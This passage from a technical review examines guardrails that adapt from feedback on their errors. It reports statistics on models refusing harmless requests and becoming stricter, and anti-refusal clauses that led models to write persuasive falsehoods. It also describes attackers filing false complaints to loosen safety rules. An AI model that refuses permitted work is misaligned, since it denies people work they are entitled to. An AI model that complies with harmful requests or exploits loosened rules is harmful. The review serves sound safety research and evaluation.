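If a harmful answer and a false refusal are equally bad, both thresholds are 0.5, which is close to LiSA's default. If a harmful answer is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2 for refusal rules and 0.8 for rules that recommend allowing. A single uncontradicted report would then activate a refusal rule, but a rule that recommends allowing would need 13. A developer who worried more about false refusals would set the higher threshold for refusal rules.

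Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option but don't claim to have shown that they control the balance between the two errors. Most broad rules that lasted gained high confidence, so varying the thresholds revealed little over 5 to 10 simulated days.

### What LiSA counts as evidence

The confidence figures are less meaningful than the formula suggests, because LiSA counts all of a day's reports as evidence for every broad rule written that day. Suppose the guardrail makes nine mistakes in a day, each a false refusal on a different subject. A new rule about sharing event schedules starts with nine supporting reports, even if only one of them involved an event schedule. Its confidence is 0.74, so LiSA can use it the next morning. The threshold would not block this rule, although Kim and colleagues say that it blocks "one-off broad memories".

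But if five of the nine mistakes are false refusals and four are harmful compliance, the same rule starts with four contradictions and LiSA withholds it, even if none of the four involves schedules. The starting confidence therefore depends mostly on the day's mix of errors. Counting only the reports that led to a particular rule would avoid this.

When LiSA merges rules, it adds their counts. If two of the merged rules come from the same day, it counts the same reports twice. This probably explains how the rule about public information reached 170 supporting reports and 2 contradictions. Each simulated privacy deployment had only 500 requests, so the guardrail would have had to get more than a third of them wrong to produce that many separate reports. A rule with such high counts is hard to withdraw. If the organisation changed its policy, it would take more than 100 further contradictions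 to bring the rule's confidence below 0.55, although new local rules might correct some decisions sooner.

Once a rule is in use, its count is biased in the other direction, because correct decisions produce no reports. If a refusal rule stops 100 harmful requests, those refusals add nothing to its count, but each reported false refusal counts against it. LiSA therefore quickly withdraws lightly supported rules, including some good ones.

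### The simulated deployments

Two of the three benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConfAIde+, test how well an assistant judges whether to share a piece of information. The original versions contained only cases where sharing was inappropriate, so Yi and colleagues changed some details of each case to create a counterpart where sharing is appropriate. The third benchmark, *AgentHarm* (2024), has harmful and harmless tasks for agents.

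The guardrail received 50 requests a day for 10 days on each privacy benchmark and 60 a day for 5 days on AgentHarm. After each day, LiSA learned which decisions had been wrong and updated its memory. Kim and colleagues then tested it on separate requests, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. They kept all versions of the same scenario together, so LiSA could not learn from one version and be tested on another. They ran everything five times.

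They compared LiSA with three other kinds of memory. Synapse retrieves similar past cases without writing rules. AGrail keeps a checklist. In the original system (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *AGrail*), one model revises stored safety checks and another deletes checks that are redundant or wrong or that block legitimate actions. ReasoningBank writes broad rules but has no local rules or thresholds. It was designed to learn from an agent's successes as well as its failures (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *ReasoningBank*), but here it received only reported mistakes, so LiSA was compared with a reduced version.

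The table shows the average F1 on the last day with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. For the last two columns, Kim and colleagues flipped some of the labels in the reports from "allow" to "refuse" or the reverse.

| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail (checklist) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse (past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
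| ReasoningBank (broad rules) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, broad rules alone produced most of the improvement. LiSA's further gain came almost entirely from local rules. Without them, it scored 0.931, slightly below ReasoningBank. Without the evidence threshold, it still scored 0.959, but its scores varied more between runs.

The threshold mattered much more when some labels were wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without a threshold, about the same as ReasoningBank. A threshold based on observed accuracy raised this to 0.883, and the Beta formula raised it to 0.917. The formula did better because it gives a rule with one success out of one a lower score than a rule with fifty out of fifty.

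These flipped labels are easier to detect than real users' mistakes would be. The guardrail can only allow or refuse a request, so if it wrongly refused one, the correct label must be "allow". Flipping that label produces a contradictory report, in which the refusal is marked as a mistake but "refuse" is marked as the correct decision. A simple program could discard every such report. A real user, however, might complain about a correct refusal, and that report would be consistent. Real errors may also cluster. If five employees objected to the same correct refusal, their reports would provide enough support for a rule that allows the request.

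LiSA's performance also depends heavily on which model writes its broad rules. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915, a larger drop than removing the local rules caused. Kim and colleagues warn that weaker models can write brittle, vague or overly broad rules, which affect many later decisions.

### Which errors disappeared

Kim and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the decision to refuse and the decision to allow. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that the F1 score for a decision doesn't depend on how the errors divide between making it wrongly and failing to make it when it was right. A false refusal is both a wrong decision to refuse and a missed decision to allow, and harmful compliance is the reverse, so each counts as an error in both scores.

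The invented figures below show the consequence for a test with 250 harmless and 250 harmful requests. The scores are close to LiSA's averages before and after adaptation.

| Guardrail | Harmless refused | Harmful allowed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, before adaptation | 80 | 10 | 0.816 |
| Lax, before adaptation | 10 | 80 | 0.816 |
| Adapted, all errors false refusals | 19 | 0 | 0.962 |
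| Adapted, no false refusals | 0 | 19 | 0.962 |

Kim and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two types of error, even in their appendix, so the improved score does not show whether false refusals fell or rose. If the guardrail started out strict, adaptation must have removed at least 61 false refusals. If it started out lax, false refusals could have risen from 10 to 19 with the same improvement in score.

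Yi and colleagues' results suggest that the guardrails started out strict, at least on the privacy benchmarks. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a neutral question about whether sharing was acceptable. According to their precision and recall figures, the three models refused 24% to 37% of appropriate cases on PrivacyLens+ and allowed only about 5% to 13% of inappropriate ones. On ConfAIde+, they refused about a quarter of appropriate cases and allowed almost no inappropriate ones. Asking the models to consider privacy norms made them stricter. Claude's refusals of appropriate cases on ConfAIde+ rose from 25% to 67%, although there were hardly any leaks left to prevent.

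If the newer models that Kim and colleagues used made similar mistakes, LiSA must have removed most of the false refusals to reach such high scores. The two published broad rules both recommend allowing, which fits this explanation. LiSA therefore probably made the guardrails less restrictive on the privacy benchmarks, but by an unknown amount. For AgentHarm, there is no similar evidence of which error was more common.

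### When users report one kind of error more often

Kim and colleagues describe the feedback as sparse because LiSA learns nothing from correct decisions, but the simulation included a report for every wrong one. Real users report far fewer. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to review 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The study excluded conversations that ended after an immediate refusal, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people object to false refusals.

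Users also differ in how often they signal a failure. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), users with the least skill at working with AI gave no sign of a problem in 85.6% of failures, compared with 22.1% for highly skilled users. Some of the inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) abandoned conversations because they didn't know they could give feedback. A guardrail that learns from reports may therefore adapt mainly to the needs of its most experienced users.

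For over-restriction, it matters more whether users report the two errors at different rates. If they never see what the system has blocked, they can't report false refusals. Sculley (2007) gives the example of a spam filter whose users never check the messages marked as spam, and warns that this one-sided feedback can severely impair standard algorithms that learn from their mistakes. Theorists call this problem apple tasting, because you can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses a version in which the learner receives the right answer after only one of its two possible decisions.

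LiSA would have little protection against over-restriction in this situation, because every report would concern harmful compliance. A new refusal rule would start with no contradictions and could take effect after a day with five reports. LiSA would create no local rules, and no false refusals would count against a broad one. The evidence threshold would filter out some rules with little support, but it would not correct the bias towards refusing.

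The bias could also go the other way, because a false refusal usually interrupts the user's work, whereas a leak may go unnoticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways agents fail. The failures participants considered most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice. Only 1 of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it, but they rated its severity 4.14 out of 5 on average. Unnecessary requests for permission, the closest category to a false refusal, averaged 1.93. But people may not bother to report something so minor, so these ratings don't establish which error they would report more often.

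Unequal reporting could strongly affect LiSA. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the guardrail makes 10 false refusals and allows 10 harmful requests every day, and users report 60% of the false refusals but only 10% of the harmful requests. A new rule that recommends allowing requests would start with 6 supporting reports and 1 contradiction, just below the threshold. If LiSA wrote a similar rule the next day and merged the two, the counts would become 12 and 2, and the confidence would rise to 0.64. A refusal rule would have 2 supporting reports and 12 contradictions, so LiSA would withhold it. After two days, the guardrail would be shifting towards allowing more requests, although both errors were equally common.

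Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, but they did not vary the reporting rate separately for each type of error. They could do this with a small change to their simulation, discarding, say, 90% of the false-refusal reports in one run and 90% of the harmful-compliance reports in another, then counting both errors on the test requests. A run with no false-refusal reports would also show how far LiSA's rules drift towards refusing under one-sided feedback. In a real deployment, someone would still have to decide whether each reported refusal was wrong.

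## Finding false refusals and deciding which ones count

Users report only some of the false refusals they encounter, so developers also have to look for them and decide which refusals were wrong. Automated searches now produce thousands of harmless requests that models refuse, and training on such requests has greatly reduced false refusals. Rewriting rules in response to false refusals is riskier. In one system that did this, clauses meant to reduce false refusals may also have led two models to answer harmful requests more often.

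### A model that refused every harmless request

OpenAI researchers trained a chatbot that got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in their tests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trace the problem to a shortage of examples of bad refusals. They had asked people to rate several answers to each request, then used the ratings to train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Only a third of the harmless requests had a refusal among their low-rated answers, so the ratings contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's training data, but the chatbot still learned to refuse.

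The feedback included some bad refusals, so it wasn't fully one-sided. The researchers corrected it by adding a refusal from a list of about 50 to the low-rated answers for every harmless request.

Their alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, penalises both kinds of error directly. People write the rules. For a request that the model should answer, the rules rank a refusal below a helpful answer. For a request that it should refuse, they rank compliance lowest and a judgemental refusal below a polite one. A language model estimates how likely it is that simple statements, such as "contains a short apology", are true of an answer. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a request $p$ is

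$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is an estimate for one statement or a combination of them. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that answers the rules rank higher also receive higher rewards.

The table shows how human evaluators judged the resulting models. The human-feedback model used the corrected ratings.

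| Training | Answers with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human feedback on safety | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine safety and the avoidance of false refusals in an F1 score, which was 97.1 for Rule-Based Rewards, 91.7 for human feedback and 95.8 for helpfulness training alone. But human feedback produced the safest model, and would be the better choice on this mix of requests if one unsafe answer were worse than about four false refusals.

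OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it for later models. Other researchers have since used rewards that count both errors, as Wang and colleagues did when training models to look up safety rules.

### EVOREFUSE: a search for refusals

To correct a rule, developers need to know which harmless requests it blocks. A list of 50 stock refusals can teach a model that refusing is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't identify those requests. *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches for them using a process modelled on evolution.

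The search starts with one request, which GPT-4o rewrites in several ways. It may add a misleading context such as an imaginary scenario, insert violent or otherwise sensitive words, or make the emotional tone more extreme. These strategies come from 500 prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench. GPT-4o also explains why each version is harmless, and another call checks the version against that explanation. The search scores the versions that pass, and GPT-4o combines parts of the best ones into further candidates, which go through the same check.

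The score can't simply be the share of answers that are refusals, because models refuse most harmless requests so rarely that a small sample would contain no refusals at all. Wu and colleagues instead sample $K$ answers $y_k$ from Llama 3.1 8B and compute

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log \hat p(\text{refusal} \mid y_k) + \frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p(y_k \mid x)\right].$$

The first term is a classifier's score for how much an answer looks like a refusal. The second term measures how confidently the model produced the answer, adjusted for the answer's length $T_k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to confidence. Requests that draw firm, confident refusals therefore score highest.

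The highest-scoring candidate becomes the starting point for the next round if it scores at least as well as the current request. If it scores worse, the search accepts it with probability $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $\tau$ shrinks over time. For a drop of 0.5, the chance is 61% when $\tau = 1$ but under 1% when $\tau = 0.1$. This lets the search leave a dead end early on. The search returns the best request from all rounds.

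The search started from 800 red-team requests and produced a test set of 582 prompts. Nine models refused 35% of them on average, compared with 19% for the next most effective set, 12% for OR-Bench and 8% for XSTest. Part of the gap comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 65% of the prompts that the search had optimised against it. Without that model, the average is 31% for this set and 20% for the next most effective one. Like the rates on OR-Bench's hard prompts, these rates don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a false refusal.

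On average, three specialists in language processing labelled 93% of the prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe. About 40 of the 582 are not clearly harmless, a share similar to OR-Bench's and larger than XSTest's. GPT-4o had approved all of them, but this check was hardly independent because GPT-4o also wrote the prompts and the explanations it was checking.

GPT-4o itself refused 27% of these prompts when asked to answer them. A model can evidently recognise that a request is harmless and still refuse it, much as the models that Meguimtsop and Acuna tested could recognise misconduct and still help with it. Asking a model to review its own refusals in a separate step might therefore find some false refusals with little effort.

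Wu and colleagues also searched for 3,000 training prompts and had GPT-4o write a helpful answer and a refusal for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the red-team requests alone, then on the red-team requests combined with different harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version refused. The last row uses preference training, which shows the model both responses and rewards it for favouring the helpful one. JailbreakV contains jailbreak attacks.

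| Training | JailbreakV | XSTest, harmless | EVOREFUSE test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 11 | 65 |
| Red-team requests only | 81 | 47 | 93 |
| With OR-Bench prompts | 70 | 10 | 45 |
| With EVOREFUSE prompts | 74 | 6 | 32 |
| With EVOREFUSE prompts, preference training | 66 | 2 | 30 |

Training on red-team requests alone quadrupled false refusals on XSTest. By the formulas in the section on safety instructions, $d'$ between JailbreakV and XSTest fell from about 1.3 to 0.95, so the model also became worse at telling the two apart. Training with the EVOREFUSE prompts raised $d'$ to about 2.2. OR-Bench prompts gave most of the improvement on XSTest, which suggests that including borderline harmless requests matters more than finding the hardest ones. Wu and colleagues' claim that their data doesn't compromise safety is true compared with the original model, but the model trained on red-team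 requests alone refused more jailbreaks.

They also looked at which words most influenced refusals. Llama refused a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor at a party" but answered when "bold" and "burst" replaced "dangerous" and "explode". Pairs like this could help a rule writer identify words that a rule should not treat as signs of harm.

### FalseReject: ambiguous requests and reasoned answers

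Zhang and colleagues used a debate between models to write the prompts in *FalseReject*. To keep the prompts varied, a language model first extracts people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts, along with the links between them. A generator then writes a request that sounds dangerous but is harmless, and a discriminator tries to determine whether it is safe. Other models try to answer it. If at least one refuses, an orchestrator decides whether the request is a valid example. If not, the generator tries again using the discriminator's comments.

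People checked the 1,100 test prompts but not the 15,000 training prompts. They kept requests that someone could answer safely given enough context, which is a looser standard than harmlessness. For example, a question might be innocent from a nurse but worrying from someone else. Refusing it outright may be a mistake, but it would not be a mistake to have a rule requiring the model to ask about the context.

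Each training answer identifies the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and ends with a summary and a caution. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 1,300 of these examples mixed with 12,000 general ones, and compared them with models trained on general examples alone. For the reasoning models, they used worked reasoning instead of ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of good answers without and with the FalseReject examples.

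| Model | FalseReject test | Hard OR-Bench | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 → 98.8 | 44.6 → 64.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5 → 99.2 | 53.3 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 97.3 → 100 | 98.3 → 100 | 17.1 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 96.7 → 100 | 97.8 → 99.9 | 32.3 → 100 |

The non-reasoning models improved less on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training data. Before training, the reasoning models answered nearly everything, including most harmful requests. They became much safer after training on answers to harmless questions. Those answers showed them how to withhold the dangerous part of what a user requests.

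However, these scores don't show that the models learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A safe partial answer counts as a success for both kinds, so a model that gave one to every request would score 100% throughout the table. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives three hand-picked examples, each pairing a jailbreak with a harmless question on similar material from EVOREFUSE or FalseReject. In each pair, the model answers both requests by helping with the legitimate part and declining the rest. This may be ideal for a chatbot, but a guardrail that can only allow or block requests still has to distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

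### From wrong refusals to rule changes

EVOREFUSE and FalseReject mainly supply training and test data. Neither paper gives such refusals to a model that writes rules. Some other systems do revise their rules after wrong blocks. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence for AI search engines against manipulative web pages, in which a language model studies both missed attacks and harmless pages that the rules removed. The model is told to identify which rule removed the page and what signs of harmlessness it ignored, and to prefer weakening a faulty rule to deleting it. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), the model that rewrites the safety prompt is told to avoid broad refusal and to state how each change might reduce usefulness.

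In *Enmo Safety*, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when false refusals lead to rule changes. Their system surrounds a chatbot with a safety prompt, keyword rules and a check on its answers. In each round, another model reads up to eight failures and proposes one edit. The failures can include refusals of harmless requests from XSTest and AgentHarm. The system rejects edits that contain phrases such as "always comply". It tests the rest on separate requests and keeps an edit only if harmful compliance doesn't rise and at least one kind of error falls.

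Only two of 11 distinct proposals took effect, both aimed at false refusals in agent tasks. One told the chatbot not to refuse requests on general legal grounds unless they involved a harm on a list of serious harms. On new requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 72.2% of harmless agent tasks with the edited prompt, 88.9% with the original hand-written prompt and 77.8% with no safety prompt. But its rate of harmful compliance was 2.7% with the edited prompt, up from zero with no safety prompt. Misinformation wasn't on the list of serious harms, and Haiku wrote persuasive political falsehoods that it had previously refused to write.

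The clauses did more damage on GPT-5.3-Codex, where harmful compliance rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. That model had refused none of the harmless requests without the clauses, so there were no false refusals to reduce. Neither rise was statistically significant, but Khan and colleagues conclude that clauses against false refusal act as permissions and that developers should test them separately on each model.

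Their next version listed more harms, tested each edit on both models and encouraged helpfulness only when the keyword rules detected no danger. On 290 new requests, GPT-5.3-Codex refused 5.3% of the harmless ones instead of 13.3% and answered slightly fewer of the harmful ones, though this improvement could be chance (p = 0.09). Haiku's false refusals stayed at 28%.

Removing or rewording the helpfulness clauses reduced harmful task completion on most of the four models tested, but refusals of harmless tool tasks rose on all four, by 4 to 28 percentage points. The keyword rules recognised only 4 of 25 harmful agent tasks, so for the other 21 the system told the chatbot that it had found no sign of harm. A rule writer can learn from a false refusal that a rule is too broad, but an exception also needs a reliable way to recognise the cases it covers.

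### When a block counts as a mistake

Unlike XSTest and EVOREFUSE prompts, a block in a deployed system has no label. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a system for AI agents that learns as it works. After each task, a language model can update the agent's written lessons, including its memory, procedures and rules about permission. Less often, the system retrains the guardrail model that checks the agent's actions. This training penalises both missed harms and needless blocks, but penalises missed harms more.

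The instructions for writing lessons require the model to judge whether a refusal was false from later evidence: the feedback on the finished task, what the user asked for and authorised, the details of the agent's actions and their results, and the final answer. The model must not infer a false refusal "merely because a Guard withheld an action", or assume that the guardrail was right because it intervened. Timeouts and badly formed commands do not count as safety blocks.

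If evidence shows that a blocked action was harmless and authorised, the lesson should record the conditions that make such an action appropriate. It must not teach the agent to get the same result another way. The block remains in force for the current task, whatever the system learns later. A single false alarm is too little evidence to change how the agent interprets the guardrail's verdicts.

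In the experiments, the benchmarks report after each task whether the outcome was unsafe and whether the agent finished the work. A blocked action never runs, so this feedback can't directly show that the action would have been safe. If a task fails and nothing unsafe happens, the block may have been a mistake, or the agent may have failed for another reason. Whether the block was a mistake has to be decided from what the user requested and authorised, which will often require judgement.

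Cheng and colleagues ran the system on 1,024 tasks in sequence, then froze it and tested it on 300 others. The table gives percentages of tasks. The middle columns cover 200 attacks in unfamiliar scenarios, and the last two cover 100 other safety tasks.

| Version | Sequence: unsafe | Sequence: completed | New attacks: unsafe | New attacks: completed | Other new tasks: unsafe | Other new tasks: completed |
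|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing updated | 28.4 | 43.8 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 73.0 |
| Lessons updated | 18.0 | 75.2 | 0 | 86.5 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| Lessons and guardrail updated | 14.0 | 76.1 | 0 | 88.0 | 23.0 | 68.0 |

Over the sequence, the full system halved unsafe outcomes and completed far more tasks, so it didn't become safer just by stopping work. It also improved greatly on new attacks. On the other new tasks, the lessons seem to have done slightly more harm than good, although a difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance. Training the guardrail on the whole sequence brought results on these tasks back to about where they had started.

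The guardrail itself became slightly stricter after its first retraining. On ATBench, another test of agent safety, it caught 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, but wrongly flagged 11.7% of safe ones, up from 10.4%. Its $d'$ stayed at about 1.9 and its criterion fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so the retraining mostly made it more likely to flag cases, whether safe or unsafe.

Cheng and colleagues don't report how many blocks were wrong or test the system without its rule about evidence, so the good results can't be credited to that rule. Their published example of learning also concerns an unsafe action rather than a wrong block. An agent sent a repair crew to a power grid without being sure it was the grid the user meant. The resulting lesson forbids changing critical infrastructure while a request is ambiguous, but allows the agent to ask or investigate further.

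### Complaints that could loosen the rules

The main objection to learning from false refusals is that people can complain about correct ones. An attacker who wants a rule removed could report the refusals it causes as mistakes, and enough consistent reports would pass an evidence threshold such as LiSA's. A judge that mistakes correct refusals for false ones could have the same effect.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead a rule writer if most refusals are correct. Suppose a guardrail refuses 1,000 requests, 950 of them harmful, and a judge reviews every refusal with 90% accuracy. The judge will find 45 of the 50 false refusals but will also mark 95 correct refusals as false. More than two thirds of the 140 reported mistakes would be requests that the guardrail should keep refusing. If a second judge with the same accuracy reviews these reports and makes independent errors, about 40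 real false refusals and 10 correct refusals will remain. If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, all 140 will remain.

*Persona Guardrail* describes several safeguards of this kind in the system that Uber uses to keep its agents within their intended jobs. A stronger model judges sampled conversations without seeing the guardrail's decision, so it can't simply copy that decision. Reviewers independently examine the cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that no single user can dominate the evidence. The model that proposes rule changes can't alter the labels or approve its own proposals, which a person must review.

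In a test of one round of refinement, the system used both wrong approvals and wrong blocks to correct its list of permitted requests. It then approved 4.7% of forbidden messages, down from 9.9%, while wrong blocks stayed at about 3.7%. The test included no deliberately false complaints, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would resist them.

Independent labels help only if reviewers agree on what they are labelling. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the labels in Mu and colleagues' automated set that marked a request as one the model should answer. Khan and colleagues found that many apparent refusals of agent tasks were statements such as "I can't execute tools", which may accurately describe what the model can do. A rule writer that treated these as false refusals would loosen safety rules that hadn't caused them.

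Another protection is to test a change on harmful and harmless requests that closely resemble each other. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such requests as training data for a guardrail at the security company Sangfor. Once people confirm a new kind of harmful request, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the new harm is help with gambling, the harmless examples also concern gambling but might discourage it or discuss it academically. The system then gives more weight to whichever kind of example the current guardrail gets wrong. A rule change prompted by a complaint could be tested in a similar way, by checking that it allows the harmless request and still blocks its harmful counterpart.

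Developers can also run every change against a stored collection of past harms, though this can show only whether the change brings back a known problem. The check in *Enmo Safety* stopped two edits that would have increased harmful compliance. But it missed the problem with misinformation, because no misinformation request had failed in the examples used to write the edits, and the test requests didn't reveal it either.

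Such a check can also be too strict. Khan and colleagues rejected one redesign because it led to a single extra harmful answer in a small test. On the 290 fresh requests, the rejected version answered no harmful requests on GPT-5.3-Codex, and on Haiku it refused fewer harmless ones than the version they kept. If a developer stores past harms but not past false refusals, the check will stop any change that brings back an old harm, but it can miss a new rule that brings back an old false refusal.
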